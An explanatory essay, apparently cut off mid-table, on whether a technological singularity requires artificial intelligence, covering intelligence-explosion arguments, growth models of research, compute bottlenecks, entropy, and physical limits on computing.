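# The technological singularity: whether it requires artificial intelligence and whether physical limits and entropy could prevent it

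## What a technological singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress accelerates itself so much that people can no longer follow or predict it. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving usable answers, often because some quantity goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to human affairs in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about progress so rapid that history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity". Von Neumann apparently had in mind ordinary progress at a faster pace.

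The version involving machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers explains the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so building it lay within human ability. Because the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design something better than anything they can, including itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. The chain continues only if design skill keeps rising with intelligence, and the argument doesn't establish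 how long each round takes. Good was wrong to think that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, though his expectation that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks much better today.

The computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and described its arrival as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it, fast progress would only produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. If no singularity came, he suggested, computer hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate the increasingly complicated work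 of designing it. People would own very powerful machines, none of which ever "woke up", and would probably remember the period as a golden age. Progress would end in this scenario because the problems became too hard for the people working on them, not because of a catastrophe or a law of physics.

### Three claims under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature. Most of the debate concerns three of them, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

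One claim, called accelerating change, is that technology helps to make more technology, so the past few decades are a poor guide to how much will change in the next few. The strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and that forecasters can use them to predict the dates of future inventions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the claim's best-known advocate.

Another claim, made by Vinge, is that we cannot predict the future past a certain point, because all past technology came from human brains and a world run by something smarter would be different in kind. The strong form of this claim, that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, goes too far. The argument for it is that you must play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. But a weak player who cannot guess the next move can still safely predict that Deep Blue will win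 and that it will not move a rook diagonally. If physical law binds a superhuman intelligence as the rules of chess bind Deep Blue, we can already predict some things about its future.

The claim of an intelligence explosion comes from Good, and Yudkowsky compares its strong form to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement sets off. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If the average stays above one, the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it. A small change in how hard the next improvement is can therefore determine whether the result is a modest gain or runaway growth.

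Yudkowsky objects that people combine these claims even though their strong forms contradict one another. Someone who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, assumes both that the future is predictable and that such machines would not speed up the trend. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way and described it as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. That may fairly describe accelerating change, but it would not count as a singularity for Vinge unless superhuman intelligence were driving it.

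### Growth curves and infinity

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity at a finite date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, slows at a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. In the table, all three start at 1 and initially grow by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles them in roughly ten years. The S-curve's ceiling is 1,000.

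| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 32 | 70 | 31 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 135,000 | 506 |
| 140 | 16,384 | about 2 × 10^15 | 943 |
| 145 | 23,170 | none (infinite in year 144) | 959 |

An observer in year 20 would struggle to tell the three curves apart. The exponential and the S-curve differ by less than half a percent, and the hyperbola is 11% higher, a gap well within the error of most attempts to measure "technology". Even in year 50, the S-curve is only 3% below the exponential.

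The curves look alike early on because their equations are nearly the same at that stage. Sandberg discusses a simple law for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it grows, g sets the pace, and φ expresses how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The table uses φ = 1.1, which makes each doubling about 7% quicker than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 144 years, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. The S-curve's equation is X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a growth rate and K is the ceiling, for instance everything there is to know. While X is small, K − X is almost equal to K, so the equation is practically the exponential one.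 The ceiling therefore barely affects the data until growth gets fairly close to it.

World population once appeared to follow a hyperbola, but later fell behind it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population estimates, and their formula reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) compares the forecast of more than 25 billion people by 2020 with the United Nations count of about 8.2 billion in 2024. Population growth peaked in 1963, three years after the paper came out, though the totals did not fall clearly behind the curve until about 1993. The earlier acceleration was real. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko examined data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth began as a slow exponential, became faster than exponential, and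 sped up again around 1700. Growth later slowed because people started having fewer children, a change the formula did not include.

Some economists rule out any φ above 1, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this standard is too strict for a model. An equation can describe growth well for a long time, then stop applying as it nears the point where it predicts infinity because some neglected factor takes over, as happened with the population curve.

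A singularity does not require infinite speed or intelligence. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of the word (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict sense in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics, if correct, exclude the strict sense. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that physics probably forbids it, but adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that a close approach to them would still transform the world. A proof that infinity is impossible therefore refutes a position that, according to Sandberg, few if any people hold. Suppose that technology follows an S-curve whose ceiling is a million times the present level, and that it gets most of the way there in ten years. Nobody living through those years would be able to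 keep up, even though the growth is finite. The important questions are how high the ceiling is and how fast progress can approach it. Chalmers argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical maximum, which seems right, but this does not guarantee that there is a way to reach that maximum.

### Two kinds of entropy

Another family of objections appeals to entropy, and here it is easy to run two quantities together.

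Thermodynamic entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles fit the state we can see. The formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a very small constant of nature. Melting ice gains entropy because its molecules leave a fixed lattice and can then be almost anywhere in the liquid, which allows far more arrangements. When a 20-gram ice cube melts in a room at 20 °C, it gains about 24.5 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room, which supplies the heat, loses about 22.8, so total entropy rises by about 1.7 joules per kelvin.

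The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, cannot fall. A perfectly insulated, sealed flask would be an isolated system. An open system does exchange energy or matter with its surroundings, and it can lower its own entropy by raising theirs. A freezer does this whenever it makes ice. As an ice cube freezes, the water loses 24.5 joules per kelvin of entropy. If the motor uses 2,000 joules to freeze the cube, the heat from the back of the freezer adds about 29.6 joules per kelvin to the entropy of the kitchen, so total entropy rises, consistent with the second law.

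The Earth is open too, since it absorbs sunlight and radiates heat into space. The second law therefore does not forbid a civilization, or a population of machines, from becoming more complex and orderly for as long as the energy lasts. But the law does mean that order takes energy to maintain. Computers need power, produce waste heat, and need people or machines to repair them.

Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a message or data source is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, because the result is usually easy to guess, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

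Thermodynamic entropy and Shannon entropy have similar formulas, but one can change without the other. Warming a book raises its thermodynamic entropy but does not change the Shannon entropy of its text. No law requires the Shannon entropy of a data source to rise, and a higher value is not necessarily worse or better, since random noise has the highest. Decay can mean a rise in thermodynamic entropy, as when a machine rusts, or a fall in Shannon entropy, as when a writer or a computer program becomes more and more repetitive. Anyone arguing that entropy will stop a singularity has to specify which kind they mean and where the boundary of the system lies.

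### Faster minds and more intelligent ones

Even with plenty of energy, it is not obvious whether speed, intelligence or both would explode. The usual argument for a speed explosion assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work. Once machines as capable as human designers do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Even an infinite series of these doublings would take only four years in total. The machines in this argument become faster but not more intelligent, and Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent. Vinge suggests that even if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, a thousand years of dog life might not add up to one human insight.

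Hutter, a computer scientist, argues that if a mind and everything it deals with speed up by the same factor, nothing changes from the mind's point of view. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought, so its decisions become better reasoned but less informed. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much can be extracted from limited information, however long a mind thinks about it.

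He then asks who would notice, using the example of a society of software minds in a virtual world whose computing power grows hyperbolically. If everything in that world speeds up together, its inhabitants experience progress at a normal pace, while the world outside seems to slow down and finally stop. They would live through an endless future in a finite stretch of outside time. Human observers could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. Neither group would witness an intelligence explosion, though the humans outside would still face a singularity in the sense of change too fast to follow.

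The weak spot in this picture is the hardware. Hutter has robots manufacture the extra computers in real factories. To minds that think a million times faster than people, a factory that takes a year to build would seem to take a million years. Unless the factories speed up as well, computing power will not grow as this picture requires. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, sorts explosions by what AI has to improve. Better software alone may be enough, or progress may also need better chip technology, or it may need more chip production too. Production has the longest delays because it requires building new plants.

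Intelligence itself may also have a maximum. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that no machine can beat. Chess has one too, but finding it by searching every line of play takes more computation than anyone can carry out, so players can keep improving without reaching it. Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored it from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the top score, though no computer could run it. The upper bound on the score doesn't show that abilities are limited, because replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) keeps the agents in the same order but lets their scores rise to infinity. How far machines could surpass humans depends on where humans stand on the scale and how much an agent slightly higher on it can do that others cannot. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top,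 but says he cannot rule it out.

That leaves two questions. The first is whether a runaway needs artificial intelligence, or whether people with better tools, institutions or brains could set one off. The second is whether something would prevent it: physical uncertainty, the decay of machines and the information they use, or problems that get harder faster than the problem-solvers improve.

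## Why a runaway is said to need artificial intelligence

Vinge thought that a singularity would need superhuman intelligence, but he listed four ways to reach it, and only one of them was a thinking computer. The others were a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The claim that only AI could set off a runaway therefore goes further than Vinge did. The argument for it has four premises:

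1. Technical progress comes from problem-solvers. Somebody or something has to find each improvement.
2. Human brains improve slowly, and there are only so many people to do research.
3. A runaway needs problem-solvers that progress itself can multiply or improve, so that each advance brings the next one sooner.
4. Only AI systems fit that description.

If all four are true, no runaway can happen without AI. Most of the dispute is about whether AI is the only thing that fits.

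Human abilities do rise a little. In a comment on Chalmers's work, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and that culture makes people more capable too. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to perhaps 90 points in 300 years, which would be enormous but well short of the gap between a mouse and a human, his yardstick for superintelligence. Cultural growth is more powerful, and Hanson thinks it has produced a gap of that size over the past 100,000 years, but Chalmers sees no reason to expect a repeat within a few centuries. The Flynn effect is also a weak rival to AI because it isn't a feedback loop. Scores have risen at a steady rate, and higher scores have not made them rise any faster.

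### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a three-step argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. These predictions hold only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops a system from using an ability it has, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build a successor.

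He expects AI mainly because he thinks the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

The move from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method for making intelligent systems, meaning a method that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. The standard way to make a human-level intelligence is to have a child, and nobody knows how to improve that method so that it produces geniuses. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers needs only a modest extension, enough to exceed the intelligence of the most intelligent human.

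To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after that, the gains would continue forever but total only about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a similar objection. Chalmers answered that his premises already require a minimum gain at every step, which makes the argument valid but leaves open whether real systems would achieve that minimum. He concedes that he has no conclusive argument. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers's defense, like that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rests on scientifically implausible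 assumptions about growth.

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have trained teachers for a very long time without such an explosion. Chalmers suspects that proportionality fails here, so that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the brain's capacity probably limits what teaching can achieve. An AI designer, however, can replace the pupil's brain as well as the lessons. The parody still shows that a sentence with the same form as Good's can be false.

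Chalmers argues that AI would be enough for an explosion, which leaves open whether something else would be enough too. He also gives a more general version of the argument that doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence. It requires only a capacity whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that same capacity. Programming ability is one of his candidates. Any system with a self-amplifying capacity of this kind would be enough, whether or not it was a computer.

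### A growth model with researchers in it

Economists have a compact way to state what a runaway requires. The growth law X′ = gX^φ describes knowledge that builds on itself, but it leaves out the researchers. A fuller version is

dA/dt = c · S^λ · A^φ

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, S is research effort and c sets the overall pace. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this form to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to allow for diminishing returns.

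The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent φ (phi) has the same role as in the simpler law. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers could discover only once.

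If c = 0.3 a year, λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and technology starts at 1, a constant human research effort (S = 1) gives dA/dt = 0.3·A^0.5. The solution is A = (1 + 0.15t)², so technology reaches 9 after 13.3 years. It keeps growing, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before.

If machine researchers replace the people and their number rises in proportion to technology, then S = A. This could happen if A stands for the efficiency of AI software, since a better algorithm that halves the computation each machine researcher needs would let the same computers run twice as many. The equation becomes dA/dt = 0.3·A^0.75·A^0.5, or 0.3·A^1.25, and its solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.075t)⁴. The denominator reaches zero after 13.3 years, so A becomes infinite at the time when human researchers would have raised it to 9.

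Machine researchers do not guarantee this result. If φ is 0 instead of 0.5, so that earlier discoveries don't help with later ones, the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.3·A^0.75, with solution A = (1 + 0.075t)⁴. After 13.3 years, technology has reached only 16 times its starting level.

| Years | Constant human effort, φ = 0.5 | Machine researchers, φ = 0.5 | Machine researchers, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
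| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 256 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 7.8 | 10,000 | 13.0 |
| 13 | 8.7 | 2,560,000 | 15.2 |
| 13.3 | 9 | infinite | 16 |

The general condition comes from setting S = A, which combines the two powers of A and gives dA/dt = c·A^(λ+φ). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is less than 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as technology advances. If the sum is 1, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If it is greater than 1, every advance raises the growth rate, and A goes to infinity at time 1/[c(λ + φ − 1)]. In the worked case this is 1/(0.3 × 0.25), or 13.3 years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) writes the same condition as λ/β > 1, where β is 1 − φ, and treats the evidence on whether AI research meets it as inconclusive.

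The condition is much harder to meet when people do the research. If their number is constant, a runaway requires φ alone to be above 1. If the workforce instead grows by 1% a year, then with the exponents of the worked case, technology settles into growth of 1.5% a year (λ divided by 1 − φ, times the growth rate of the workforce). This is ordinary exponential growth, and it lasts only as long as the workforce keeps growing.

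The model has two limits. First, as Ord remarks, a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion of labor, in which the machine researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards the result as roughly a lower bound, because the machines could also work on their own intelligence. Second, progress could become extremely fast without satisfying the condition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology as a whole, which makes λ + φ equal to −0.65. Yet when its calculation takes rapid growth in AI research effort as given, technology rises about fiftyfold in a decade, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. The loop in that calculation is far too weak to sustain itself, but adding many machine researchers from outside it, paid for by investment in more computers, would be enough to make progress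 too fast for people to keep up with.

### How a scarce input can cancel the runaway

The worked case has so far left out computing power. Real AI researchers need it for experiments, and better software does not create more computers. Suppose the available computers can support the experiments of only ten times the original research effort. Technology then follows the runaway curve for 5.8 years, until A and S both reach 10. After that, additional machine researchers have nothing to run their experiments on, so effective effort stays at 10. After the full 13.3 years, technology has reached 90. This is ten times what human researchers would have reached, but technology is no longer heading for infinity, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

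Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this happens. The answer depends on how easily thinking can replace computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully, and the condition for a runaway is still λ + φ > 1. If σ is below 1, the lack of computing power to test ideas limits total research effort however many machine researchers there are, and a runaway occurs only if φ > 1. If σ equals 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power in research. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, for example, a runaway occurs only if γ is below one third.

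Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so the two inputs looked like good substitutes. When they counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra thinking useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing power has become cheap relative to wages, while frontier experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and for every company and year they had to assume that research used a third as much computing power as training, a ratio from one news report about OpenAI. I would not put much weight on either number, but together they show that the answer depends on whether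 researchers need computing power in general or experiments at full scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible shortages besides computing power for experiments: human labor for whatever AI cannot yet do, computing power to run the machine researchers, computing power to train their successors, and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines the case in which people still do some of the research. It derives one threshold for AI's efficiency and another for its capability, and whichever has the lower return determines whether growth keeps accelerating. Running more copies of a system therefore won't keep growth accelerating if none of them can take over the tasks that people still do.

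AI makes a difference to whether a runaway happens only if ideas get harder to find but a growing number of researchers, with enough of the essential inputs, can more than compensate. If φ were above 1, human researchers could set off a runaway by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu give as a reason to find such a value implausible. If φ is below 1 and some essential input is scarce, even AI will not set one off.

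### The loop that people once drove

People once met the condition too. For most of history, better technology meant more food, which supported more people and therefore more inventors. If population rises in proportion to technology, then S is proportional to A, and the equation is the same as for machine researchers. The economist Michael Kremer studied this loop in 1993, using population estimates going back a million years. According to Ord's summary, Kremer found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size, and his equations produced hyperbolic growth in both people and productivity.

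Von Foerster's hyperbola, which covered two millennia of population estimates, describes the same pattern. In its simplest form, population is proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity and t is the present year. A population on this curve doubles in half the time remaining before t*. The next doubling takes 500 years when t* is a thousand years away, and 50 years when it is a hundred years away. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) observes that the idea has returned as a hypothesis about software, and uses an equation of the same form.

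The human loop ended when people chose to have fewer children, because research effort (S) then no longer rose automatically with technology (A). In the model, a sum of λ + φ above 1 was therefore no longer enough for a runaway. Machines have no comparable choice. Anyone with a spare computer can run another copy of an AI, and probably will if the copy earns more than it costs.

If Kremer's account of this history is roughly right, the loop can close without AI. Population figures for the distant past are educated guesses, though, and a rough fit to them cannot prove what caused the growth. But the human loop was never too fast for people to keep up with. The fastest doubling of world population took 37 years, from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 5 billion in 1987, and even with the highest birth rates, a new inventor takes two decades to grow up.

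### Why the length of a cycle matters

The equations above treat progress as a smooth flow, but real improvement comes in rounds. Someone designs a better system, builds it, tests it and uses it to develop the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and he proves that it matters more than the size of the improvement. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds happen before that date, so the rounds must keep getting shorter. If the first round takes a year and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a week, only finitely many fit into any period, and capability stays finite no matter how much each round adds.

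So growth that is faster than exponential need not lead to infinity, although it always does in the simple power-law equation. Ord expects a lower limit on generation time. In the plausible scenario he sketches, growth starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as machines take over more of the work and generations get shorter. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off.

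A singularity requires only that change become too fast to follow, not that it become infinite. In practice, this depends on how short each round of improvement can be. Suppose each round makes the problem-solvers 10% better. Doubling their ability then takes a little over seven rounds, which is about 180 years if a round lasts 25 years, less than four years if it lasts six months, and less than two months if it lasts a week.

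An AI's generation time depends on which part of it is being improved. According to Ord, it takes seconds for an AI to redesign the software scaffold around a model, months to improve how developers train a model, and decades to invent a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips. The faster kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects them to run out if nothing else changes. Koichi Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, likewise argues that hardware upgrades must wait for physical experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten.

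### The rival routes

The same test applies to the other proposals. Nobody has run most of these loops even once, so the times in the table, except those for AI, are rough guesses based on the steps involved.

| Route | Length of one cycle | Can progress multiply the problem-solvers? | Is it a form of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection or gene editing | 20 to 30 years | Hardly, since every child has to grow up | No |
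| Brain-computer interfaces | Years for a new implant, less for its software | Only the artificial part | Increasingly, as the device does more of the thinking |
| Brain emulation | Decades to the first one, then perhaps hours to copy it and months to modify it | Yes | Yes, by Chalmers's definition |
| Networked humans | Months or years for a new tool, over 20 years for a new researcher | Slightly | No, unless the network itself does the thinking |
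| AI | Seconds to decades, depending on the part | Yes | Yes |

Embryo selection means choosing, from several embryos, the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. It could form a loop, because the more intelligent people it produces might find better methods of selection. Laboratory techniques might one day produce several generations of embryos in a few years, with nobody growing up in between, but nobody would be better at designing the next round until the resulting children were adults. Chalmers also expects limits from the speed of biological processing and the architecture of the brain, and he suspects that enhancement which keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

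Brain-computer interfaces have advanced much less than AI, although Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier road than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. His own figures suggest that one reason is bandwidth. A link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. But a book of half a million characters contains about 4 million bits in plain text and would take 11 hours to come through such a link, longer than most people need to read it. Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, enough to send the book in four seconds, but it would require a vast web of very precisely placed electrodes, and the brain would still have to understand what arrived. Adding a new channel alongside the existing senses would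 be harder still. His best idea for that was to let the brain grow up around the device, beginning with experiments on animal embryos.

Even if engineers solved all this, the biological part of the system would still improve slowly while the electronics improved quickly, and the electronics would soon be doing most of the thinking. Chalmers counts a mind with nonbiological components as artificial by definition. One need not accept that definition for somebody with a small implant, but the interface does seem bound to turn gradually into AI unless it remains tied to the pace of the brain.

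Brain emulation would copy the workings of a particular brain into software. Chalmers does not think it is obviously extendible. Once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. But its owner could run it on faster hardware, make thousands of copies and experiment on them, so it would meet the requirement that progress can multiply the problem-solvers, even if nobody understood how intelligence works. Chalmers classes an emulation as AI, and it would certainly be an artificial system. Somebody who reserves the term for minds that engineers designed or trained could fairly say that a runaway based on emulation would not need AI, but that is a disagreement about the definition of AI.

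One existing alternative to AI is the scientific community, which Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* argues is a self-improving system. Individual scientists do not become much more intelligent, but better instruments, communications and models spread among them, and the community as a whole learns faster. On this view, an AI that improves itself will be much like the scientific community, only faster. The essay describes a machine equivalent to 100,000 high-end humans running at 100 times human speed. It argues that the machine would understand nothing that those humans couldn't have understood given enough centuries, so AI would bring the same progress at earlier dates.

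That may be true, but it doesn't show that a singularity could happen without AI, because a singularity depends on how fast progress is relative to human beings. The imagined machine does as much thinking in one year as 10 million people. If it gets through a century of normal science every year, humans could not keep up, even if they would eventually have reached the same point. The essay does support the weaker conclusion that AI may not be needed to reach any particular level of technology.

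Vinge thought in 1993 that the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list of possible routes to the singularity and might bring it on first. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) still included the possibility that the internet itself comes alive, along with a newer one, the aggressive success of fine-grained distributed systems. More than three decades after his first list, the internet has connected billions of people and spread ideas much faster, but it has not come alive. A network lets people hear of one another's results sooner, but they still read, think and learn a profession at the same speed, and these soon become the slowest steps.

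### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Why AI should do better is the subject of a list by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*. The authors, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, name six advantages of digital over biological intelligence:

- **Input and output speed.** Today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing speed.** More computing power lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
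- **Memory.** Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have already memorized large parts of the internet.
- **Independence from the hardware.** An AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly even while it is running.
- **Lossless copying.** A copy includes everything the original has learned as well as its code, and operators can pause it, store it or restore it.
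- **Sharing of experience.** Identical copies can pool what they learn directly, without putting it into words.

All six grow as computers improve, which makes them relevant to a runaway. A faster computer also helps a person, but it doesn't change the person's brain. Copying probably matters most. A human researcher takes over twenty years to raise and train, and the next one has to start from nothing. Once a single AI has learned to do research, a second copy needs only the computing power to run it. This is the assumption S = A in the growth model, and no biological route comes close to meeting it.

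Genewein and colleagues also compare how humans and machines improve over time. Humans improved through changes in their genes, through culture (writing down what one generation learns so that the next can start from there) and through cooperation, which lets people specialize. Genetic change is so slow that culture and cooperation account for most recent gains. AI has a counterpart to each, and it can quickly edit its counterpart to genes, which is its own code and design. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved through the counterpart to culture. Its design stayed fixed while each version learned from the games of the last, and it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go.

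Brains may have some advantages over digital machines. The paper accepts that analog computation, the kind found in brains, could in principle use less energy. It also discusses the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world precisely because they can exchange so little information with it. A machine that can take in everything might never need to form such abstractions. Training on human writing seems to pass on many human abstractions, though it is unclear whether that is enough.

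These advantages would matter even if machines never became more intelligent than people. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. Each of its thoughts might be one a human physicist could have, but no human institution could work as fast.

### Is AI strictly necessary?

Taken literally, the claim that only AI can close this loop is false, because a growing population did so for thousands of years. The growth model doesn't require the researchers to be machines. It requires either that research effort rise with technology or that φ be above 1, and the second possibility would need no AI at all. There is no good evidence for such a high φ, and the falling productivity of human research suggests that φ is lower, but this is an empirical matter rather than a logical one. Brain emulation would also meet the requirement,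 if it isn't counted as AI.

A weaker claim is much easier to defend, namely that AI is the only loop now available that might be fast enough. The human loop depends on births and two decades of upbringing. Embryo selection has the same delay, implants leave the slow part of the system in place, and emulations don't exist. People can already copy AI at will, and it does some of the work of improving itself.

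There is also reason to expect any singularity to require something like AI, whatever started it. As long as people carry out each step of an advance, it can go no faster than they can read, think and agree on what to do next. No individual can follow all of science even now, but somebody has understood each piece. For progress to outrun human beings altogether, something else must do much of the thinking, and if that something is a product of technology, most people would call it artificial intelligence.

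## Physical and mathematical ceilings on computing

AI systems that do research run on computers, so any limit on computing also limits a runaway based on AI. Physics limits how fast a computer can work, how much it can store and how little energy it can use. A singularity does not need infinite computing power, so whether these limits could prevent one depends on how far they lie above present machines. More ordinary constraints, such as slow memory or a shortage of electricity, might also stop progress long before computing reaches those physical limits.

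### Five limits from physics

In the table, c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant (which sets the scale of quantum effects), ħ is h divided by 2π, k is the constant from the entropy formula, and T is the temperature in kelvins.

| Limit | Formula | Typical value | What it caps | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | t ≥ d/c | 1 nanosecond per 30 cm | How soon distant parts can respond to each other | No signal outruns light |
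| Landauer | E ≥ kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature | Energy lost per erased bit | The operation destroys information |
| Bremermann | rate ≤ mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram | Speed for a given mass m | All the mass serves as energy for computing |
| Margolus–Levitin | rate ≤ 4E/h | 6 × 10^33 steps per second per joule | Speed for a given energy E | Each step leads to a fully distinguishable state |
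| Bekenstein | I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10^42 bits for 1 kg within a radius R of 10 cm | Storage for a given size and energy | Gravity is weak, and all the mass counts as energy |

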